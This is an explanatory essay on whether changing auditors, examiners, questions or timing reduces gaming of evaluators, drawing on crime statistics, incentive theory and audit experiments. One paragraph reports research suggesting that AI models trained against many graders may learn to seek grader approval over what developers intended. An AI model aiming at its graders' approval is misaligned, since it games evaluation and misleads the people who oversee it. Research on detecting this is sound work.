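# Does changing the examiner stop gaming? Evidence from auditor rotation, varied exams and inspection

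## What gaming an evaluator means, and why institutions change the evaluator

Many institutions rely on evaluators, meaning people or bodies whose judgement has consequences for those they judge. Auditors check company accounts, examiners mark papers and inspectors visit hospitals, and their verdicts can decide a grade, a licence or a career. Gaming an evaluator means getting a better verdict without improving the quality it is meant to reflect. Institutions have long tried to make gaming harder by changing the evaluator, the questions or the timing, so that nobody can prepare for a fixed test. It is much less clear whether people respond by doing better work or by learning to please evaluators in general.

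### A fall in recorded theft

A well-documented case of gaming occurred in Washington, D.C., around 1970. Richard Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on making the capital a model city for law enforcement, and the usual measure was the FBI's Crime Index, a count of seven serious offences. A theft counted only if the stolen property was worth $50 or more, and the police themselves set the value. After several years of increases, the city's Index total fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970, and recorded thefts of $50 or more fell from 11,508 to 9,414.

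A newspaper reporter then found thefts that the police had valued at about $49. In some of them, insurers had paid the victim several hundred dollars more. The police replied, reasonably, that it is hard to value property that has disappeared, and that such errors had always occurred. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, therefore looked for a change in the errors. A new police chief, Jerry Wilson, had taken over in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their districts. Before his arrival, the monthly counts of thefts above and below $50 rose and fell together, but afterwards the connection nearly vanished. In other large cities, the share of thefts above $50 rose gradually with inflation, while Washington's share dropped sharply in 1970. The police said this was because stations had stopped keeping petty thefts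 in separate complaint books, which increased the count of small thefts. Seidman and Couzens removed all thefts under $5, and the pattern remained.

An outside firm, Ernst & Ernst, later audited the figures. Its auditors sampled thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65 in each fiscal year from 1970 to 1972. The share valued below the $50 threshold rose from 41% to 54% and then 64%. The auditors estimated the values afresh and found 74 errors in 440 reports, 64 of which had made the theft look less serious than it was. After correction, the shares were 32%, 48% and 43%, so they no longer rose every year. The auditors had better information for 1972 than for the earlier years, and probably missed errors in those years. The audit also started too late for a comparison with the period before Wilson. Seidman and Couzens concluded only that "at least part" of the recorded fall came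 from downgrading, and could not say what an honest count would have shown.

The same department's figures were in trouble again in 2026. The city's inspector general found that controls over crime data had broken down between 2015 and 2025, and traced classification errors to the 2013 closure of an independent unit that had reviewed the figures (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The inspector general did not indicate fraud or intent, but a separate internal investigation led to the proposed firing of 13 top police officials, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*.

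### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American social scientist Donald Campbell cited an early version of the Washington study in his 1970s paper "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change". The paper states Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. The undervalued thefts are an example of a corrupted indicator. Campbell illustrated the distortion of a process with police departments that were under pressure to raise their "clearance rate", the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a batch of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the pressure to raise the rate changed who went to prison and for how long.

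Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, was originally a narrower claim about economic control, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to steer behaviour. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* attributes the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997. Goodhart and Campbell noticed the problem independently, Campbell first, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). Campbell's version suits the study of evaluators better because it covers damage to the work being measured as well as to the measure.

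In another of Campbell's examples, private contractors in Texarkana were paid to teach children who had fallen behind at school, with the fee depending on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. This is evaluator-specific gaming, which works only on a particular evaluator or test. A test with different items would have removed the advantage. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he noted that at least one earlier writer doubted it.

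### The judge, the questions and the timing

An institution can disrupt evaluator-specific gaming by changing the evaluator through rotation or random assignment. Rotation replaces an evaluator after a fixed term, usually on a date known in advance. The best-known example is rules that require a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. Random assignment chooses the evaluator by lot, so those being evaluated can't choose or predict who it will be. Courts often form panels of judges this way (*Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, The Regulatory Review, 2019). A new evaluator makes knowledge of the old one's habits useless and ends any friendship or dependence between the two sides. Christopher Hood, a scholar of government, lists "contrived randomness" as one of four basic ways of controlling public officials in *Control Over Bureaucracy*, alongside competition, mutuality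 and review.

Changing the questions makes it harder to prepare only for what will be tested, but it does not alter the relationship between the evaluator and those evaluated. Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, compared this with an unseen examination, where a student's safest course is to study the whole syllabus. They were writing about the star ratings that the English National Health Service (NHS) gave its hospitals and other organisations. Bevan had helped to develop those ratings. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but not how the assessors would score them. After managers and others demanded more openness, the assessors began to publish lists of targets before the results. Bevan and Hood wanted to restore some of the uncertainty, for instance by keeping the weights of the targets unpredictable. They gave the example of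 a (probably apocryphal) Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who does not know whether the planners will measure the weight or the number of nails has some reason to make usable ones.

Institutions can also vary the timing and conditions of an evaluation. An inspector may arrive at a care home unannounced, or an agency may test the same product in several settings. The aim is to see ordinary conduct rather than a performance put on for the visit. Bevan and Hood trace this idea back some two centuries to Jeremy Bentham.

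Unlike an unforeseeable change, one announced in advance gives people time to prepare and lets them know when they can relax. A company that knows it will have a new auditor in two years can tidy up before then, and can begin to study the newcomer on the day of the appointment. Advance notice can also make an organisation examine itself carefully, and Bevan and Hood warned that purely random inspection would lose that benefit. They also thought that managers who cannot tell what will be assessed may give up on strategy and treat the assessment as a lottery.

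Random selection does not always make audits unpredictable, either. Between 2016 and 2019, the Indian state of Jharkhand assigned audits at random but without replacement to officials who ran a public employment programme, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Officials could see who had already been audited and who was still waiting. Suppose there are ten offices and one is drawn each year. An office still waiting faces a 10% chance of an audit in the first year, 50% in the ninth and 100% in the tenth, while an office that has already been audited faces no chance of another. If every office went back into the draw each year, each would face a 10% chance every year.

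### Three possible results

The hopeful case for varying evaluators is that good evaluators all reward good work, even though each examiner has favourite topics and each inspector has blind spots. Suppose an hour spent on quality adds one point to every inspector's verdict, while an hour spent learning one inspector's preferences adds three points to that inspector's verdicts and nothing to anyone else's. Over five visits from the same inspector, the hour spent on preferences brings fifteen points and the hour spent on quality brings five. If a different inspector comes each time, the hour spent on preferences brings only three points and the hour spent on quality still brings five, so effort should move towards quality.

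Different evaluators still have things in common. They often share a training and a professional vocabulary, they are short of time, and they rely on documents that the other side has written. A confident manner or a tidy file may please nearly all of them. So there may be a general skill of working out and supplying what any evaluator rewards, separate from the quality being judged. If an hour spent on that skill adds two points to every verdict, it adds ten points over the five visits, even if a different inspector makes each one. That makes it the best use of the hour when inspectors change, though it was only the second-best under a single inspector. If it added only half a point per visit, honest work would be a better use of the hour. Changing the evaluator makes tricks that work on one person less useful, but whether quality or polish replaces them depends on how much effort or money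 each takes and how well evaluators can tell them apart.

Changing the evaluator may also have very little effect. The new evaluator may follow the old one's checklist, or the unseen questions may come from a pool that everyone knows. People may have had no tricks specific to the old evaluator, or the stakes may be too low for anyone to change their behavior. A reform can also have mixed effects, with some people improving their work and others improving its presentation.

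"Quality" covers both competence and integrity, which can vary independently. Competence is the ability to do the work well, and integrity is the disposition to do it and report it honestly, even when nobody is looking. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, sorted public service providers by motive, from "saints" who volunteer their own failures, through "honest triers" and "reactive gamers", to "rational maniacs" who reject the system's goals and hide what they do. Their example of an honest trier was the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, which made no attempt to conceal evidence of very high death rates in its heart surgery for children. On their account, its integrity was sound even though its results were terrible. Their example of a rational maniac was Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients and who seemed able to stop when he thought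 he was under suspicion.

Honesty and competence are separate, and a reform can improve one without the other. A new inspector or a surprise visit might have caught Shipman sooner, but it would not have improved the skill of a surgeon in Bristol. A less predictable exam may push students to learn more of the syllabus without making the cheats among them more honest. Evidence that a reform made company accounts more truthful is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone ran the company better. Honesty and competence can also affect each other over time. Bevan and Hood feared that honest providers would see gamers win, conclude that honesty put them at a disadvantage, and start gaming too.

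### Why a second measurement is necessary

We cannot tell from the verdicts alone which of these results has occurred. A rise in scores under changing evaluators could mean that the work has improved or that those being evaluated have become better at pleasing evaluators in general. Scores may also fall while the work improves, because old tricks have stopped working. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood (2006) listed four situations that look the same from outside when an organisation reports that it has met its targets: all is well; the organisation has done well on what the targets cover but neglected the rest; it has met the letter of the target but missed its purpose; or it has missed the target and hidden the fact.

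The reported gains in England were large. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Spot checks of data at 55 NHS organisations found errors, but not enough to overturn the national trends, so the gains cannot be dismissed as false reporting. Yet eye services in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients were thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result. Family doctors had a target to offer appointments within two working days. In a survey, 30% of patients reported that their practice would not let them book three or more working days ahead. Practices could meet the target this way, and the data collected for it could not show the restriction.

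That survey served as a second measurement, an independent measure of the same quality with no stakes attached, used to check whether gains on the first were real. If both rise, the improvement is more likely to be real. If only the scores rise, that suggests gaming, although the two measures may simply cover different parts of the work. The second measurement has to resist the kinds of gaming that worked on the first. A second panel of inspectors who are also impressed by tidy files would repeat the first panel's mistake. Campbell's law also applies to the second measurement once officials start using it to hand out money or blame.

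Ideally somebody takes the measurement before and after the reform, and also in places the reform did not reach, but few institutions do this. The Washington auditors could test the recorded values of stolen goods by revaluing a sample, but to count the crimes that had never reached police records, they would have had to ask victims. A national survey from the 1960s, which Seidman and Couzens cite, indicated that about a third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries went unreported.

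AI researchers face the same question. They train models against graders, the people or automated processes that score a model's output, and often against a great many of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that aims at the grader's approval and a model that aims at what its developers wanted will act alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing. They expect more training to favour the approval-seeking model, because keeping track of graders helps in many different tasks. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the related hypothesis that more varied training makes such "reward-seeking" more likely.

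## What economic theory predicts when examiners and tests vary

Economists have long studied how people divide their time between several kinds of work when only some of it affects their pay. Several of their models can help decide whether an institution should hide its questions, vary its scoring or set a new test each year. In these models, uncertainty can encourage honest work under certain conditions, but the models mostly leave out skills that impress every examiner. A small example shows how much this omission matters.

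### Ten hours before an exam

A candidate has ten hours to prepare for an oral exam. An hour of learning adds 1 point to the mark from any examiner. An hour spent studying one examiner's habits, such as a favourite topic, adds 3 points with that examiner and nothing with anyone else. An hour spent on general presentation, such as practising a confident delivery, adds *g* points with every examiner. Only learning adds competence, but the candidate cares only about getting the highest expected mark.

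Suppose the candidate will face one of *n* equally likely examiners and does not know which. An hour spent on one examiner's habits is then worth 3/*n* points on average. With two examiners that is 1.5 points, which is still more than an hour of learning earns. With three examiners the two earn the same, and with four or more, learning earns more. The return to presentation does not depend on *n*. The table gives the expected mark from spending all ten hours on one activity.

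| Possible examiners | Learning | One examiner's habits | Presentation, *g* = 0.8 | Presentation, *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

If *g* is 0.8, a candidate who faces four or more possible examiners spends all ten hours learning. If *g* is 1.2, the candidate stops studying the examiners' habits once there are three examiners, but works on presentation instead and learns nothing. That candidate scores 12, compared with 10 for an honest one. Enlarging the pool from five examiners to five hundred makes no difference in either case. Announcing the examiner's name in advance undoes the effect of the pool, because the candidate can again earn 3 points an hour by studying one person. A rotation with a known successor therefore gives much weaker protection than a lottery.

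In practice the first hour of almost any activity is worth more than the tenth. Suppose that the points from each activity grow with the square root of the hours, so that four hours bring only twice as much as one. The candidate now divides the ten hours in the proportions 1 for learning, *g*² for presentation and 9/*n* for all the examiners' habits together. With one examiner and a *g* of 0.8, about 8.5 hours go on habits and 0.9 on learning. With a very large pool, learning gets 6.1 hours and presentation 3.9. If *g* is 1.2, the large pool leads to 4.1 hours of learning and 5.9 of presentation. With diminishing returns, the candidate therefore switches gradually as the pool grows, instead of suddenly. A larger pool always brings some extra learning, even when *g* is above 1, but it also brings extra presentation, and the ratio between them still depends only on *g*.

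### Effort follows the marks

The standard account of how people split their effort between tasks is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its main examples is the American controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to drill the basic skills on the test.

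In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention given. Pay consists of a fixed sum and a bonus that rises in proportion to measured results. The worker moves attention to whichever task pays more per hour, and will do both only if they pay the same. If nobody can measure creative thinking, a school can't pay a bonus for it, so a school that wants teachers to teach both creative thinking and basic skills must offer no bonus for basic skills either. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks. They proved that a fixed wage is best for a building contractor when the customer can measure punctuality but not courtesy and attention to detail, provided the job is worthless without those unmeasured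 qualities. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

Tasks may also help or hinder each other. When the school can measure only the basic skills, and teachers put some effort into both kinds of teaching, the best bonus has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. C₁₂ measures the extent to which work on one makes work on the other more tiring, and C₂₂ measures how quickly work on the untested skills becomes tiring. If teaching grammar makes it easier to teach essay-writing, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. If the two compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, possibly below zero.

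The examiner never changes in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but the model suggests that a new examiner would help when they measure something the old one missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed other remedies. An employer can weaken the incentives, or split the job so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. They allowed for workers who manipulate the measure itself, as managers do with accounting figures, but did not develop that case. Weaker incentives would at least reduce the temptation to invest in presentation, which changing the examiner does not do.

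### When to announce the questions

Most tests cover only part of a subject, so a school has to decide whether to reveal which part. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this decision with deterring drivers from speeding. Suppose a syllabus has ten topics and the exam covers two of them. Knowing a tested topic is worth 10 units to a student, while learning a topic takes a strong student 1 unit of effort and a weak student 4. If the school keeps the questions secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing and is worth 2 units on average, so the strong student learns all ten topics and the weak student learns none. If the school announces the questions, both students learn only the two tested topics.

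Keeping the topics secret therefore leads each strong student to learn eight more topics and each weak student to learn two fewer. Total learning rises as long as more than a fifth of the students are strong, though the weak ones learn nothing. Lazear concluded that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the desired action difficult, which for weak students means announcing exactly what the test will cover. The result also depends on how many topics the school can afford to test. If it could afford to test five of the ten, each topic would be worth 5 units under secrecy, and even the weak students would learn them all.

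Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that random periods of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. Patrols too thin to deter anybody when spread evenly over the year may deter drivers when concentrated in a crackdown, if the drivers can tell that one is under way.

The comparison with speeding leaves out skills that help on every question. The driver's equivalent would be a radar detector, which is useful wherever the police are waiting. Suppose exam technique is worth 3 units on any question. Two questions then earn the student 6 units for certain, so a weak student who would have learned nothing under secrecy will still take a course in technique if it costs less than 6 units.

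### When to hide how the marks will count

An institution can publish everything it will measure but keep secret how much each part will count. Jeremy Bentham argued for a similar kind of secrecy in 1830, saying that civil service candidates who could not foresee the content of their tests would find "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine when the benefits of uncertainty about the weights outweigh its drawbacks. They find that secrecy can be useful even when the employer can measure everything, whereas Lazear had fixed the number of topics that a test could cover.

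In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker has two tasks and finds one of them harder, but the employer does not know which. If the employer publishes a formula that pays the same for both, each worker does only the easier task. Paying more for one task does not fix this, because workers differ in which task they find hard. A contract that gets one worker to do a hard task is even more attractive to a colleague who finds that task easy, and who will then do only that task. Ederer and colleagues proved that if pay rises linearly with measured results, no menu of published contracts can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

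Now suppose that the employer promises to let a coin decide which task will earn the higher rate, and the worker must choose how to work before knowing the result. Someone who dislikes risk will do some of both as a form of insurance. In the case where the losing task earns nothing, and the worker does at least some of each, the gap between the two efforts is

ln λ / (*r*β)

where λ is how many times as costly the harder task is, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and β is the rate of pay. If one task is 20% more costly than the other, ln λ is about 0.18, and doubling either *r* or β halves the gap. A worker who does not mind risk has no use for insurance and spends all the effort on the easier task, just as under a published formula.

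The coin makes pay less certain, so the employer has to pay more on average to keep the worker. Openness is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker finds both equally easy or is not averse enough to risk, or if the employer does not care enough about balance. When the employer does care about balance, secrecy is better if the worker only very slightly prefers one task, or if measurement errors are very small or nearly identical across the two tasks. In such cases a little risk, or risk that the worker can easily avoid, is enough to balance the work, and the employer does almost as well as one who knew the worker's preference. Ederer and colleagues accept that a more complicated published formula could in theory do better than the coin, but they think people would struggle to understand it.

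Balanced effort is good in this model because both tasks are useful. If candidates are instead unsure about examiners' quirks, the same caution leads them to divide their effort between ways of gaming. In the ten-hour example, a candidate who faces two possible examiners can spend five hours on each one's habits and be sure of 15 points with either. Ederer and colleagues used American law schools to motivate their model. U.S. News published the weights in its rankings, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' employment. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise the median entrance score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Hiding the weights would make it harder to choose between the two tricks, but a cautious dean could respond by using both.

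### A new test every year

A wholly new test would make old answers useless, but it would also make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. Testers usually put the two on a common scale by repeating some questions, and teachers can coach pupils for the questions they expect to return. Giving pupils one of several versions at random does not solve this, because by the second year teachers know that every pupil will get a version from a small set that has already been used.

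Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed avoiding the common scale by paying teachers according to their pupils' ranks. The education authority groups each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in similar classrooms. At the end of the year they all take the same test, and each pupil gets a percentile within the group. A pupil at the 70th percentile has done at least as well as 70% of similar pupils, so the teacher has in effect won 70% of the contests between that pupil and the others. The authority adds up the percentiles for each class and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total. Only the order of the pupils matters, so next year's test can have entirely different questions and a different format.

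The right bonus depends on how much teaching raises the chance of winning. Suppose an extra hour of teaching is worth $10 per pupil to society and adds 2 percentage points to a teacher's chance of beating one rival. A prize of $500 for each pupil who wins then makes the hour worth $10 per pupil to the teacher too. Barlevy and Neal proved that such a bonus can lead teachers to choose the socially best amount of effort for every pupil, provided luck plays a large enough part in the contests and rivals are well matched. If teachers privately know how talented they are, they all make less effort than would be best, and a higher bonus may bring them closer to it.

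Their appendix models a choice similar to the one between learning and presentation. An hour of proper teaching adds one unit of skill. An hour of coaching adds θ units of skill, with θ less than 1, and also raises the score as if the pupil had learned another μ units. Teachers coach whenever θ + μ is greater than 1. Barlevy and Neal think it reasonable that μ rises with the share of repeated questions, so a fresh test should lower θ + μ and make teaching worthwhile again. Presentation in the ten-hour example is the case where θ is zero and μ is *g*.

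Barlevy and Neal define coaching by its connection to past exams, as memorising old answers, learning techniques for a particular format, or practising on old papers. New questions would not lower μ for a technique that works in any format. The contest would not help either, because a technique that raises a pupil's score also raises the pupil's rank. If every teacher taught it equally well, the ranks would stay the same and would not show how much time the schools had spent on it.

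Ranks also cannot show whether pupils as a whole are learning more. Barlevy and Neal therefore recommended giving a separate test, without stakes, to random samples of schools. They read Campbell's law as a warning against using one measure both to reward people and to track progress. The separate test would expose coaching specific to the main exam. It would be less useful for detecting general test-taking technique, because pupils could use that technique on both tests.

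*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China that gives the pay scheme some support. Teachers on pay-for-percentile outperformed those whose bonuses depended on the class's average score or average gain. The trial compared ways of turning scores into pay, so it supports the contest but provides little evidence about the value of a wholly new test. Barlevy and Neal did not expect their scheme to stop outright cheating or to reward qualities, such as creativity, that a test may not cover.

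### What could work against presentation

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) gives exact conditions under which a scoring rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming the score, in a model where they can invest effort in several ways. It also shows that whenever any "reasonable" scoring rule can bring about the desired effort, a simple linear one can too. So if no linear rule works, a more elaborate one is unlikely to help. If working on presentation improves everything an examiner can see, and does so with less effort than learning, moving marks from one feature to another won't make learning the better choice.

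Examiners who differ in what they notice could reduce gaming. The ten-hour example assumed that everyone rewards presentation equally, but in a mixed pool *g* is an average. Suppose most examiners give 1.2 points for an hour of presentation and a few give nothing. If those few make up more than a sixth of the pool, the average falls below 1. Learning is then the best use of the time, as long as there are at least four possible examiners. Ten examiners who all reward a confident manner therefore do less to encourage learning than four examiners, one of whom ignores it. An institution could also lower *g* by asking questions that a fluent but ignorant candidate cannot answer. None of these models gives a figure for *g*, so its size in practice has to be measured.

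### Who bears the uncertainty

The employer in Ederer and colleagues' model has to compensate workers for risk, because they could otherwise take another job. School pupils cannot usually refuse an exam or demand anything in return for a less predictable one, so they bear the risk themselves. Part of that risk is luck in which topics come up. If a pupil knows five topics out of ten and the exam covers two that are kept secret, there is a two-in-nine chance that both are familiar and the same chance that neither is. Pupils with identical knowledge may get full marks, half marks or nothing. A longer exam would reduce the role of luck but take more time to sit and mark. Announcing the two topics would remove luck almost entirely, but the marks would then not measure knowledge of the other eight.

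Secrecy harms weak candidates most if it leads them to give up, as in the example of the ten topics. Cautious candidates may study the whole syllabus, as the examiners want, but they worry and spend hours on topics that never come up. A more confident rival may gamble on a few topics and score higher.

Secrecy can also fail, which benefits people with the right contacts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. In the ten-hour example, a candidate who learns the examiner's name from a friend can earn 30 points, while everyone else earns 10 by studying.

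## Experiments that changed who does the judging

The economic models don't show how much people gain from knowing their evaluator, or what they do when they lose that advantage. Experiments can answer part of this because a researcher can change the evaluator and keep everything else the same. In a laboratory, the researcher can also see every bribe and false report, which outsiders rarely can in a ministry or a company. A large trial in real factories in the Indian state of Gujarat later showed that changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked made their reports far more honest.

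### Bribes between strangers

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in posts where corruption was a risk. The economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea on students in Bonn. He described the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published it in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

Half the students played firms and half played public officials, for 30 rounds. In each round a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the currency of the game. An offer cost the firm 2 talers even if the official refused, and an official who accepted received three times the bribe. She then made an honest decision or a corrupt one, which helped the firm but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to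 stop playing. The instructions used neutral language that never mentioned bribery. The table gives the payoffs in talers.

| | Honest decision | Corrupt decision |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30, everyone else −3 |
| Bribe of 6 accepted | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48, everyone else −3 |

An official who has taken a bribe of 6 talers earns more if she then decides honestly, and the firm ends up 8 talers worse off than if it had offered nothing. A firm that meets the official only once should therefore offer nothing. If the two meet in every round, the firm can stop paying an official who cheats it, so she has a reason to do what it paid her to do.

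When each firm stayed paired with the same official, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers a round, and officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3% of rounds. When Abbink randomly re-paired them every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and the share of corrupt decisions to 14.3%. Officials rejected bribes about as often as in fixed pairs, but those who accepted were less likely to make the corrupt decision in return. Players' average earnings rose from 29.59 to 32.22 talers a round, because each corrupt decision cost the rest of the group more than the pair gained.

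Abbink took the fixed-pair figures from an earlier experiment with the same software and almost the same instructions, so players were not randomly assigned to fixed pairs or rotation. Under rotation, each firm kept meeting the same three officials in a varying order, though the players did not know this. Abbink called the procedure staff rotation, but it matched firms and officials at random for every meeting, and neither side could recognise the other. When a ministry moves its officials every five years, a firm still deals with each of them for five years. Abbink himself described his version as idealised.

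Later experiments suggest that rotation affects officials more reliably than it affects the people who bribe them. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour for a bribe when they faced strangers. German firms anticipated this and paid fewer and smaller bribes. Špalek (2020), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour if they took a bribe. In that setting, rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

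### Auditors with a fixed term

Fear of dismissal is a more ordinary reason than bribery for an auditor to please a client. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) studied it in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, with participants playing managers and auditors. Van Elten (2018) describes the game in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*. A manager made an investment, and the auditor learned privately whether its profitability was high or low, then reported on it for a flat fee. An auditor who misreported faced a fine, but one who reported low profits could lose the client and then earn nothing for at least one round. The same pair could stay together for all 25 rounds unless there was a rotation rule, which moved the auditor to a new manager after four rounds at most.

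Dopuch and colleagues compared four regimes: no rule, compulsory retention (which stops the manager from dismissing the auditor), compulsory rotation, and both together. Auditors were less willing to slant their reports in the two regimes with rotation. Where nobody had to rotate, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several rounds, and the reports became more favourable to them. But those managers also invested more, which a regulator who counted only slanted reports would have missed.

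A four-round limit also leaves most of the pressure on the auditor in place. Van Elten notes that the auditor is financially independent only in the last round before the change, and until then can still be dismissed for an unwelcome report.

Long relationships had better results in Van Elten's own experiment. In 16 sessions with 240 students, auditors negotiated with managers on behalf of investors, and either stayed with one manager for several rounds or had to rotate. Those who stayed formed closer relationships, negotiated more constructively and were more willing to reject a bad outcome, so investors did best when auditors stayed. The advantage disappeared when the auditor had too little power over the manager. This difference in power may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree, since close relationships did harm in the game where the manager could dismiss the auditor.

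### When a new auditor is too trusting

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) tested a common argument for auditor rotation, that a newcomer will be more sceptical. In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, they found that this depends on the question the auditor has in mind. Their subjects were 226 American college students, according to INCP's *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism*. The students played managers and auditors in anonymous pairs over a computer network, and only some auditors had to rotate.

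The manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could lie about the choice. The auditor decided whether to believe the manager and chose a cheap or an expensive audit. A cheap audit was better for the auditor if the manager reported conservatively, and an expensive one was better if the manager reported aggressively. The manager did better to report aggressively if the audit was cheap and conservatively if it was expensive. Each player therefore gained by predicting the other's choice correctly. No pair of choices was stable, because an expensive audit made conservative reporting attractive, which made a cheap audit attractive, which made aggressive reporting attractive again.

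Bowlin and colleagues led some auditors to think about how likely a manager's claims were to be true, and others to think about the risk that they were false. In their own summary, *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, they report that rotation helped the first group, because auditors in long relationships became too trusting. In the second group, the rotating auditors were the ones who were too trusting. They attribute both results to confidence. An auditor who knows a manager well can easily think of reasons to support whichever possibility the question raises, whereas a newcomer finds it hard to support either.

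Publicity for the study tended to report only half of this. The University of Illinois (2015), for example, announced that rotation "inhibits rather than encourages" scepticism, which was true only of auditors who already had a sceptical question in mind. The journal published a correction to the article in 2024. Bowlin and colleagues suggested that telling auditors to look for falsehood might be cheaper than rotating them. Their result also matters for the general skill of satisfying evaluators, because the manager's claims cost nothing to make, and a newcomer who cannot judge the person making them may be easier to persuade than a long-serving auditor. Mandatory rotation could then make a convincing manner more valuable.

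### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

These games isolate the effect of the payoffs, but only by removing much of what makes rotation disruptive or easy to evade. The auditors in Dopuch and colleagues' game learned the true profitability without having to look for it, so rotation could not cause any loss of knowledge. A real auditor may need years to understand a company's books. Abbink's officials needed no training for a new post, and his players could not talk to other pairs, whereas a real firm can ask its competitors which officials take bribes.

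Students have no licence or professional reputation to lose. Those in Abbink's experiment earned an average of about 36 German marks (some 18 euros) for an hour and a half, which was good pay for a student but far less than a career is worth. A session of 25 or 30 rounds also gives people little time to find a way around a new rule. Most importantly for the question of general skill, a firm in Abbink's game could not prepare an impressive file or rehearse a confident answer. The drop in corruption therefore shows that one kind of evaluator-specific gaming lost its value, but not whether people would have turned to presentation if the game had allowed it.

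Some researchers have used professional auditors, though usually with imaginary clients. In an experiment by Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde (2011), which van Elten reviews, auditors proposed corrections to a client's overstated income. Those who had let the same error pass the year before, when it was still small, proposed smaller corrections than those who had played no part in that decision. This supports the argument that a newcomer has no past mistakes to defend. Arel, Brody and Pany (2006) told some auditors that they would have to hand over the client after the current year and that their successor would review their work. These auditors said they were more likely to issue a critical opinion. Van Elten doubts how much this proves, because the instructions made the right answer almost obvious and nobody faced a real successor.

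### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. By 2009 few people trusted these reports. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). Plants in the study that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the readings they reported.

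The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 plants that qualified for such audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, a lottery assigned an auditor to each plant under the new system. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever readings they reported. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.

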